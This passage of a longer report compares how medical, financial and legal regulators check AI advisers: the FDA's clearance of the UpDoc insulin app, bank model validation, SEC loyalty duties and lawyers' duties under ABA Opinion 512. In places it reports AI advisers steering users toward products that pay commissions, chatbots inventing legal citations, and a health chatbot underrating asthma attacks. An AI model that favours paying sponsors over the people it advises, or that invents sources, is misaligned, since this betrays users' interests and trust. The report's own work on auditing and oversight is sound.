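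General chatbots mostly avoid review for a different reason. Device law depends on what the maker intends the product to do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although many people use chatbots to diagnose themselves. The FDA can look past a disclaimer to how a company designs and markets its product, but its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI didn't settle whether it will do so for general chatbots. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this first among the questions left open.

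The FDA reviews software that a company builds and says is for adjusting insulin doses, but nobody has reviewed a general chatbot that gives a diabetic the same instruction. This gives the chatbot's developer a good reason to keep its claims vague.

### What UpDoc may decide

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Its maker, a Californian company of the same name, applied on 29 September 2025, and the FDA cleared the app 85 days later (FDA, 2025). The predicate was d-Nav, an older program that calculates insulin doses. The FDA classified UpDoc under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value" calculators because that is where it puts drug dose calculators.

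The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. Separate software applies the clinician's rules and calculates the next dose. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, no adjustment can exceed 20%.

UpDoc is not allowed to diagnose. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the app follows the plan, which might mean a lower dose or a snack. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A general chatbot would instead try to help with the symptom, which tends to lead to problems.

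The company did no clinical testing for its FDA application. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the evidence consisted of software documentation, cybersecurity information and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. An earlier trial at Stanford tested a voice system for managing insulin. Digital Health Insights reports that patients using the system reached the right dose sooner and had better control of their blood sugar than patients receiving standard care. But that trial ended in December 2022, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). GPT-4, one of the models that UpDoc reportedly used in 2024, came out in 2023. The trial is therefore better evidence for the dosing method than for the software that now talks with patients.

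Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, points to the language model's recording of what patients say as the step that matters most. The model can't choose the dose, but it can pass the wrong facts to the fixed rules that calculate it. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, a reading inside the usual target range becomes one well above it. The rules could then work correctly and still produce an increase that the patient doesn't need. The 20% limit would prevent some of the harm. An auditor would want an error rate for this step. The FDA reviewed the company's software tests, but neither of the agency's public documents on UpDoc gives one.

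### Has the FDA authorised generative AI or not?

On 10 June 2026, more than five months after the clearance, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. This is probably because the FDA's public documents on UpDoc describe "voice or chat interfaces" and never use the words "generative" or "language model". UpDoc announced its clearance on 25 June, calling the product the first of its kind to use patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links that announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics was at first unsure whether UpDoc meant a newer clearance, but by August it also cited the December one.

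In September, MedTech Dive still wrote that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". That may be an oversight, but it can be read as nearly true, since fixed rules set the dose in the cleared device and the language model only handles the conversation. The evidence suggests that the FDA has cleared a device that talks to patients through a language model, but not yet one in which a language model decides the treatment. The closest candidate may be RecovryAI's patient-facing product, which the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in March 2026. That status speeds up review but doesn't permit sale.

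A patient who looks up UpDoc in the FDA's database can't find out which language model or version it uses. As argued in the previous section, an audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds. UpDoc's clearance doesn't publicly state those conditions for the language model, the part of the product most likely to change.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule works for a hip implant but is awkward for software, so Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will check each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA finished its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August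 2025, although Covington notes that the first plans date from 2020.

UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

- new default settings, such as the normal range for fasting glucose;
- newly approved insulins;
- more dosing options, such as counting carbohydrates;
- improvements to the interface, including new languages;
- new ways of entering data.

The updated software must pass every test, and its dosing logic must still always produce the same dose for the same inputs. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

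Such strict conditions are possible because a dose calculator has right answers. They would be hard to write for open conversation, where two good replies can have few words in common. Even UpDoc's list has a weakness. Translating menus into Spanish is a small change, but letting the app interpret spoken Spanish would be a larger one, for which an auditor would want new test cases.

Replacing the language model isn't on the list. For a change outside the plan, the company first assesses for itself whether the change is big enough to need a new submission. If it wrongly decides that it isn't, it is breaking the law, but the law can be enforced only if somebody notices. A third party could usefully review these assessments, because the company has an obvious interest in finding that no submission is needed.

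### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA didn't address whether it has the legal authority to implement the paper's ideas. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence are offering information, directing someone to act, acting under supervision and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only offers information.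 Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't lower its risk. The FDA would look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure, not a safe default.

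The evidence would come from a "competency-based" assessment, modelled on how the medical profession examines and credentials doctors. It starts with benchmarking, which tests the software on many cases without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and the safety ones include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose and expressing uncertainty. Others cover medical knowledge, asking the right questions, arithmetic such as calculating doses by weight, and performance across accents and dialects. Software that acts on its own would also need human approval before doing anything irreversible.

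The next step is clinical confirmation, which could be as light as running the product on past patients' questions. In "shadow deployment", the product runs alongside real care with its answers hidden from staff. Trained actors could play patients, clinicians could grade answers in real cases, and the riskiest products might need a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The product could be judged against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice".

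Two of the FDA's aims fit the earlier sections. It wants to test the finished product as patients will get it, not the underlying model alone. It also wants the judges of the answers, including any language model used as a judge, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter adds that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run parts of the assessment or look after the test cases, which would be quite close to a third-party audit before release. There is a precedent in the FDA's accreditation of private reviewers, who do the initial work on some 510(k) applications before the agency makes the final decision. No such reviewer handled UpDoc, according to its entry in the FDA database.

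The comparison with doctors is useful but limited. A medical school can examine a student on a sample of topics because a person who handles strokes and meningitis well will probably recognise a bad asthma attack. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke and meningitis case but usually underrated the asthma attack. Because software can fail in areas where no doctor would, testing it on a sample of topics reveals less about its overall competence than the same test would for a student.

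The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would confidentially describe the model's training data, known failures and policy on updates. Manufacturers who build on the model could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would partly solve the problem for small customers who can't get an audit of a model they rent. But the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company that sells mostly to other industries seems to have little reason to file one.

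### Less proof before sale, more watching after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians read a sample of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a premarket study covers one version of a product on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. It has promoted the approach since 2024 and sells services to the companies that would benefit, but its point about versions is correct.

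The method of monitoring matters more than the amount. Suppose a symptom chatbot makes a serious error in one consultation in 1,000. A premarket test with 300 cases has only about a 26% chance of catching at least one, so the company releases the chatbot. It handles a million consultations in its first year, and clinicians read a random 1% of them. In those 10,000 conversations they find about ten serious errors, by which time the chatbot has made about 1,000.

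In a staged release, the same clinicians would read the first 10,000 answers before patients did. They would find about as many errors in the same time, and hardly any patients would receive bad advice. Without this step, more postmarket monitoring mostly gives a more accurate count of harm that has already happened.

The trade also requires a regulator that can act on what it learns. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. If the FDA does need new powers, relaxing the premarket tests before it gets them would be rash.

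### What business, doctors and patients asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Nearly everybody wants oversight to depend on risk, including doctors, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. They disagree about who should decide how risky a product is and who should be responsible for it.

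The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber likes the two axes but says neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers could place a product on them consistently, because the line between informing and directing isn't clear. It wants worked examples, and it wants requirements to rise gradually, since companies would otherwise design products to fall just below a threshold. It would also replace claims of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The asthma result is a good argument for that change.

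The Chamber's other main request is weaker. It doesn't want the FDA to treat a product as riskier just because patients use it. It says the rating should depend on whether adequate safeguards stand between the output and a clinical decision. That principle is fair, and an app that prepares questions for next month's appointment would count as low-risk under it. But someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home at night usually has no such safeguard, and chatbot users in the British experiment chose no better than the control group. By the Chamber's own test, many products for patients would rank near the top of the risk scale.

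Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The groups are right about the model and the product. Their argument is weaker for conditions at their own facilities, because no developer knows, for example, when a particular clinic's nurse goes home.

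An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, which closed in December 2025, gives a clearer picture of what patients want. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted no new requirements.

### European inspectors and American hospitals

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does itself. EU states designate and supervise them. A notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical file, including the clinical evidence. It examines the file for every product in the highest-risk class, and a sample of files for most medium-risk devices. Certificates last up to five years. The notified body returns at least once a year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

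European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that a notified body must certify, so a tool that American hospitals can buy without any review may need a certificate in Germany. These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to ease the classification of some software and drop the five-year limit on certificates. A general chatbot can also avoid review in Europe, because whether the law applies depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

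The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organisations ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, tell patients about it, protect their data, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor performance and report problems. They announced that a voluntary certification would follow. This is the only one of the three schemes aimed at the site where patients get the advice, which is where the imaginary clinic's fault lay.

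| | FDA review | EU notified body | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned sale, or a significant change | Planned sale, then yearly visits | The hospital's decision to take part |
| Who checks | A public regulator | A private body that the manufacturer chooses | A private accreditor |
| Criteria | Equivalence, or safety and effectiveness | The safety and performance rules in EU device law | Good management of AI |
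| Access | The manufacturer's evidence; power to inspect | Technical file, quality system, site visits | The hospital's policies, records and staff |
| Who pays | The manufacturer, through fees to the regulator | The manufacturer, directly | The hospital |
| After failure | No legal sale | No certificate and no legal sale | No certificate, but the hospital can keep using the tool |

The European arrangement is the closest of the three to a third-party audit, and it has the familiar weakness that manufacturers choose and pay their inspectors. For years, a French company sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone under a notified body's certificate.

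### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has tried treating software more like a practitioner than a device. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that accepts certain conditions. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic can use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines but excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor reading each one.

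This is a staged release, and it follows real patients, which most 510(k) applications don't. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error are still compatible with a serious-error rate as high as 1.2%. Renewals are probably safer than first prescriptions because a doctor has already chosen the drug, so the true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it. Utah also can't waive federal law, and it is an open question whether software that renews prescriptions is practising medicine, which the states regulate, or is a device, which the FDA regulates.

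The pilot also raises a question of loyalty. Doctronic announced a price of $4 per renewal. If the company earns the fee only when it renews a prescription, it makes nothing by telling a patient that she no longer needs the drug. That incentive is small for one prescription but could matter over a million. Doctors checking 250 renewals one at a time would be unlikely to notice if the fee affected the software's decisions, but a comparison of renewal rates with and without the fee would show it.

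### Safe, effective and disloyal

None of these checks tests whether the product is loyal to the patient. The FDA's ten benchmarking elements include coercive language but nothing about conflicts of interest. The FDA does ask about researchers' financial interests when a company submits a clinical study, but UpDoc did not submit one. Innolitics mentions that the American Diabetes Association, whose guidelines many clinicians follow, invested in UpDoc in June 2026. There is no sign that this affected anyone's treatment. UpDoc has little room to favour a brand because the clinician chooses the insulin, but a product that recommended the drug itself would have much more room to do so.

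The FDA might not be able to refuse an AI adviser that favors a paying manufacturer, even if it knew about the payments. Suppose an adviser recommends a brand of insulin whose maker pays the developer, over a cheaper version that works equally well. The patient pays more, but both insulins are safe and effective, and the adviser is too, in the FDA's sense of those words.

A worse case, involving much simpler software, has already occurred at Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic health records. The company took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and let it help design an alert about pain, which appeared while doctors were treating patients and ran for almost three years. The alert was decision support for professionals, who could in principle have questioned every recommendation, but it appeared on their screens millions of times before federal prosecutors found the payments.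 In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

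## Finance: independent validation of models and duties to clients

Finance has no general equivalent of the FDA's review before sale. American banks check their own models, mainly to protect the bank. Investment firms are responsible for the advice they give, whatever software produced it, and they have a legal duty of loyalty to clients, which medical device review does not cover.

### How banks check their models

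A bank uses models to decide whom to lend to, what its investments are worth and how much it could lose in a bad year. Model validation is a check of such a model by people independent of those who built it. The best-known description of it is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, and the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks. Their guidance has three core elements:

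- evaluating whether the model is conceptually sound, by examining its reasoning, data and assumptions;
- monitoring it in use, to confirm that it still works as markets, products and customers change;
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened.

All three depend on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. These critics need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. A skilled statistician lacks influence if the head of lending can safely ignore them.

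Validators are independent of the model's builders but usually work for the same bank. The 2011 guidance treats validation as an internal process. A bank may hire outsiders to help, but someone inside has to judge their work. Internal auditors then check whether the validators are doing their job, and government examiners can review the whole process. As defined in the first section, this is a first-party check, subject to public supervision.

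Such a check is weakest when the bank profits from a fault. The guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

### Validating a credit model

A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The validator first reviews the reasoning behind the model, checking whether the developers have evidence for each factor they chose and whether the borrowers in their data resemble the bank's customers. The validator also changes one input at a time. A small rise in income should lower the estimated risk slightly, and if it doubles the risk, something is wrong.

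Next comes back-testing, in which the validator compares the model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Here are invented results for 10,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Range that chance would usually produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1%) | 4,000 | 40 | 43 | 28–52 |
| B (3%) | 3,000 | 90 | 96 | 72–108 |
| C (6%) | 2,000 | 120 | 128 | 99–141 |
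| D (12%) | 1,000 | 120 | 171 | 100–140 |

For *n* loans with a default probability of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is about 10.3 in band D. The usual range is roughly two standard deviations either side of the prediction, and the 171 defaults in band D are almost five standard deviations above it. Borrowers don't default independently, since one factory closure can ruin hundreds of them, so the true ranges are wider. But a general downturn would probably have raised defaults in the other bands too.

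The validator finds that the bank had started taking customers from a broker who specialises in self-employed people, and the developers' data contained hardly any self-employed borrowers. The bank sends every band D application to a loan officer until the developers rebuild the model. It also records how often officers overrule the model and how those loans turn out, because if the officers keep doing better than the model, it probably needs more work.

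This is a serious check, and tests of medical chatbots rarely have anything as good as 10,000 known outcomes. But it measures success for the bank. If the model predicts that a borrower will repay a ruinously expensive loan, the prediction counts as correct even if she empties her pension to keep up the payments.

### What breaks with a rented language model

Suppose the same bank adds a chatbot to its app, built on another company's language model, and customers ask it what to do with their savings and debts. The validator can't examine the model's reasoning as before, because there is no list of factors to review and the developer keeps the training data and internals private.

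Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder still for a chatbot. With a credit model, the bank knows within a year which borrowers defaulted. But if a chatbot tells a customer to keep her savings in cash, the bank can't tell from later events whether the advice was right. Shares may rise 20%, and cash could still have been the sensible choice if she was about to buy a house. She may also have ignored the advice. And if the bank waited 12 months for results, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

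The 2011 guidance anticipated part of this problem. It tells banks to demand evidence and test results from vendors, and to validate their own use of a product even if they can't see the code. In that case they should rely more on two methods:

- **Sensitivity analysis** changes the inputs slightly. For a chatbot, the validator can reword a customer's question or run the paired tests described earlier.
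- **Benchmarking** compares the results with another source. The validator can put the same 500 invented customers to a second model and have financial planners read the cases where the two disagree.

Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. The guidance likewise warns against false comfort when any model matches its benchmark.

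The bank also loses influence, one of the three things effective challenge requires. Its validator can restrict the chatbot or recommend another supplier, but has no authority over the developer's engineers. If the model tends to understate the cost of credit card debt, the bank can add an instruction to the system prompt and test again, but the next release may undo the fix.

### The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI

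On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but drops the expectation of a review at least once a year. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

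A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but older forms of AI remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a statistical model that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot that gives the same applicants financial advice. Novelty is a poor reason to check something less, but the supervisors had a practical difficulty, since back-testing doesn't work on open conversation. The old guidance also fit generative AI poorly, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates and said only that banks should also control more qualitative methods rigorously.

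The timing was unfortunate because the OCC, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), expected that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC promised a request for information on the subject in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance. By June, supervisors were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an association of state regulators published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

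In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term it takes from a recent executive order and applies to ordinary AI as well. The framework assesses risk by the possible consequences, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

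This is a sensible way to rank AI advisers, and the framework also suggests more independent validation where failure would be costly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. But the framework sets no requirements for banks, so it gives examiners good questions to ask but no standard that a bank could fail. None of its sixteen components, which include privacy and cybersecurity, is devoted to conflicts between the bank and its customers.

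### The duty follows the firm

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that advises clients about securities for pay remains a fiduciary when software gives the advice. It can't defend a bad recommendation by saying that the algorithm chose it. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Act requires the firm to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The firm must also eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them clearly enough for the client to give informed consent.

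A robo-adviser registers with the SEC or a state much as a human advisory firm does, by filing a form that describes its services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. SEC staff don't test the algorithm before launch, and the Investment Advisers Act forbids a firm from implying that the government has approved its abilities. An adviser that works only through an interactive website can register with the SEC without the $100 million in assets normally required, so small new firms can reach clients nationwide.

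Any testing comes later. Wealthfront, a Californian robo-adviser, offered a service that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills, and told clients that it monitored their accounts for "wash sales", in which an investor buys the same security back too soon and loses the tax benefit. In 2018 the SEC found that Wealthfront had not done this monitoring for more than three years, and that wash sales had occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the service. Wealthfront paid $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. An auditor could have caught this in days by checking the claim against a few hundred accounts.

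Compliance problems were common among online advisers, not only at Wealthfront. In 2021 SEC staff reported on a round of examinations in which nearly all the firms had received a letter listing deficiencies. Some had never tested whether their software produced advice that suited clients' objectives. Others asked clients too few questions to know what those objectives were.

The SEC's examination priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 again included whether automated tools give advice that fits investors' profiles, whether firms' claims about AI are accurate, and whether firms supervise their use of it. These examinations come closer to a loyalty audit than anything in bank validation or device review, because examiners can demand contracts, emails and records of who paid whom. But SEC staff have recently examined only about 10% to 15% of advisers a year, which implies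 an average gap of seven to ten years. With a new model every two months, an adviser could go through 40 to 60 models between examinations. The SEC does examine riskier firms more often.

The Act is also limited to advice about securities, so this duty of loyalty doesn't apply when a bank's chatbot recommends a bigger mortgage, a costly savings account or a second credit card. Decisions about these products may be the most important financial decisions many households make.

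### The rule that would have required loyalty tests

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to test their technology for conflicts of interest before using it, periodically afterwards and after any material change. If a firm found that a tool put the firm's interests ahead of investors', it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

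The firms would have done these tests themselves, but the rule would still have filled the gap described in the earlier sections, because it covered loyalty and applied before release. In the paired test, the adviser shifted six percentage points towards a product that paid commission. Under the rule, the firm would have had to correct that shift even if it had told every client about the commission.

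The SEC argued that software can steer millions of people at once, in ways they can't see and a notice won't counteract. Opponents replied that existing duties already covered conflicts of interest and that the proposal was far too broad. The proposal applied to any method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which could include a spreadsheet, and to any firm interest factored into the method, so a firm might have dropped a harmless retirement calculator to avoid the paperwork.

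Critics had good reason to object that the proposed rule was too broad, but the SEC could have addressed this by limiting it to tools that recommend products or place trades. Instead, in June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said that any future rule would require a new proposal.

### Testing on real customers in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs an AI Live Testing programme, in which firms try AI systems in real use with advice from FCA specialists and a technical contractor, Advai. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* reports that the first group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and that some of the systems gave financial advice or helped people with debts. QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that a second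 group started in April 2026 and continues until the end of the year.

The FCA's live testing programme involves real customers, which most benchmarks lack. But firms apply to take part, so a firm that is nervous about its product can stay away, and results from a dozen or so careful volunteers are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) schedules the evaluation for the first quarter of 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether the programme has prevented any harm.

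In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice, partly from the live tests. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, criticised firms for building tools that had no defined need, excluded vulnerable consumers or could not do all that was claimed for them. An auditor could check for all three problems before launch. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Firms had raised a related concern about the transparency of other companies' models when the FCA consulted on live testing, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*.

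In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission told licensed firms to treat investment advice from a language model as a high-risk use. Firms should validate the model, have a person check its output for factual accuracy, test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI. The Hong Kong guidance therefore covers a kind of system that the American guidance of April 2026 leaves out, but none of its steps tests whether the advice puts the client's interests ahead of the firm's.

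| | Bank model validation | SEC examination | FCA live testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or changed model, usually before first use | SEC staff select a firm that is already operating | The firm applies |
| Who checks | Bank staff who didn't build the model, or consultants the bank hires | A public regulator | The firm, with FCA specialists and a contractor |
| Criteria | Whether the model works as the bank intends | The firm's legal duties and its own claims | Existing FCA rules, with no separate pass mark |
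| Access | Extensive for the bank's own models, limited for rented ones | Legal power to inspect records | Whatever the firm brings to the tests |
| Who pays | The bank | The SEC | The firm pays for its own work, the FCA for its staff |
| After failure | The bank restricts, repairs or rejects the model | A deficiency letter, or enforcement in serious cases | Advice on repairs; the FCA's usual powers still apply |
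| Loyalty | Not tested directly | Examiners can check conflicts and disclosures | No published test for conflicts |

### The same advice from a general chatbot

A general chatbot can advise someone to sell her shares and buy a particular fund, in the same words as a registered robo-adviser, without going through any of these checks. It is unsettled whether American law makes the chatbot's developer an investment adviser. The Act applies to anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A developer could argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in that business. It could also cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that newsletters with impersonal advice fell within the Act's exclusion for publishers. But a chatbot that bases its recommendations on a user's age, debts and investments is giving personal advice, so the comparison with newsletters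 is weak.

If a court found that the developer was an adviser, the developer would owe the user a duty of loyalty, even if it had not registered. Otherwise the user would have to rely on general consumer law because, as Greenwood found, the large developers do not accept that duty in their terms of service.

In Britain, 40% of young investors wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots, according to Grice. The FCA has considered whether to regulate them after a review of AI in retail finance, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. For now, it wants developers to add clear and consistent disclaimers. It is also taking six of the review's recommendations into its existing work and plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

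A disclaimer might correct the mistaken 40%, if they read it, but it wouldn't improve the advice. A customer who loses money on a regulated firm's bad advice can complain to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate her. A chatbot user who followed the same advice generally can't take a complaint there.

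## Law: licensed people and untested software

Medicine and finance have developed patchy ways of checking software, but the legal profession mostly checks people. It examines lawyers before they can take clients and can disbar them afterwards, but no state bar tests the software they use.

In most American states, a future lawyer must earn a three-year law degree and pass a two-day bar examination and a short test on professional ethics. A committee then reviews the applicant's character, looking for crimes, unpaid debts and dishonesty.

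Loyalty depends on rules that apply once a lawyer starts practising. Before accepting a client, a lawyer must check whether the firm already acts for someone with opposing interests. Some conflicts are allowed if the clients give informed consent, but others bar the lawyer from taking the work. A lawyer who breaks these rules risks a reprimand, suspension or disbarment. Discipline is slow and usually starts with a complaint, but the risk of losing their livelihood gives lawyers a reason to be careful with every client. This deterrent doesn't apply to chatbots or their developers, which have no licence that a bar could take away.

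### The lawyer as the check

The profession's main answer to generative AI is to hold the lawyer responsible for it. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, set out how in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their own rules on the ABA's. It applies existing duties to AI:

- Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require.
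- They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- They must tell clients about the AI if clients ask, or if its output will influence an important decision in the case.
- They must check citations before filing anything in court, and correct any errors.
- Managers must set policies and train staff.
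- A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time the work took, not for the time the software saved.

One of the ABA's examples is a small audit. A lawyer who wants software to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested it on a smaller set, read those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate. The ABA gives no number for the smaller set. By the rule of three, software that summarised 30 contracts accurately could still get one in ten wrong. The ABA also says little in the opinion about whether the tool favours anyone, such as a publisher that wants lawyers to cite its textbooks.

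Checking that a cited case exists is the easiest of these duties, since anyone can look it up in minutes. Invented citations have been a well-known problem since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving invented material by 23 November 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October.

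Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had only 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth, though he will probably add more as he finds them. He doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", and he may be right. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, so a few hundred cases a quarter is probably a small share of the filings that use AI. But the database leaves out every invented case that a court failed to notice or mention, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

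Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The cases involving lawyers are more relevant to Opinion 512. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026, 28 concern people without lawyers and 18 concern practicing lawyers. Nine of those lawyers faced financial penalties, from $1,000 to $17,200, while none of the self-represented people did. Three of the 18 had used LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products made for lawyers. In another entry, neither a prosecutor nor a judge caught invented cases, and Georgia's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order.

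Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, so it doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful. Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because the other side has a strong reason to look them up. It is harder to catch a chatbot's failure to mention a client's best defence, because there is no citation to check.

States are starting to turn the profession's advice into law. California is one of the first to regulate attorneys' use of generative AI explicitly, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026).

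### Chatbots and the ban on unauthorised practice

Opinion 512 doesn't cover the companies whose chatbots people use without a lawyer, but the older ban on the unauthorised practice of law might. In most states, it is illegal to give other people legal advice or draft their court papers without a licence, though anyone may represent themselves.

The ban began as a protection against incompetence. In *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 Illinois case that Kalish describes, the court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. It saw the licensing law as protection from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late 1800s, lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. Since then, it has been hard to separate the ban's protection of the public from its protection of lawyers' income.

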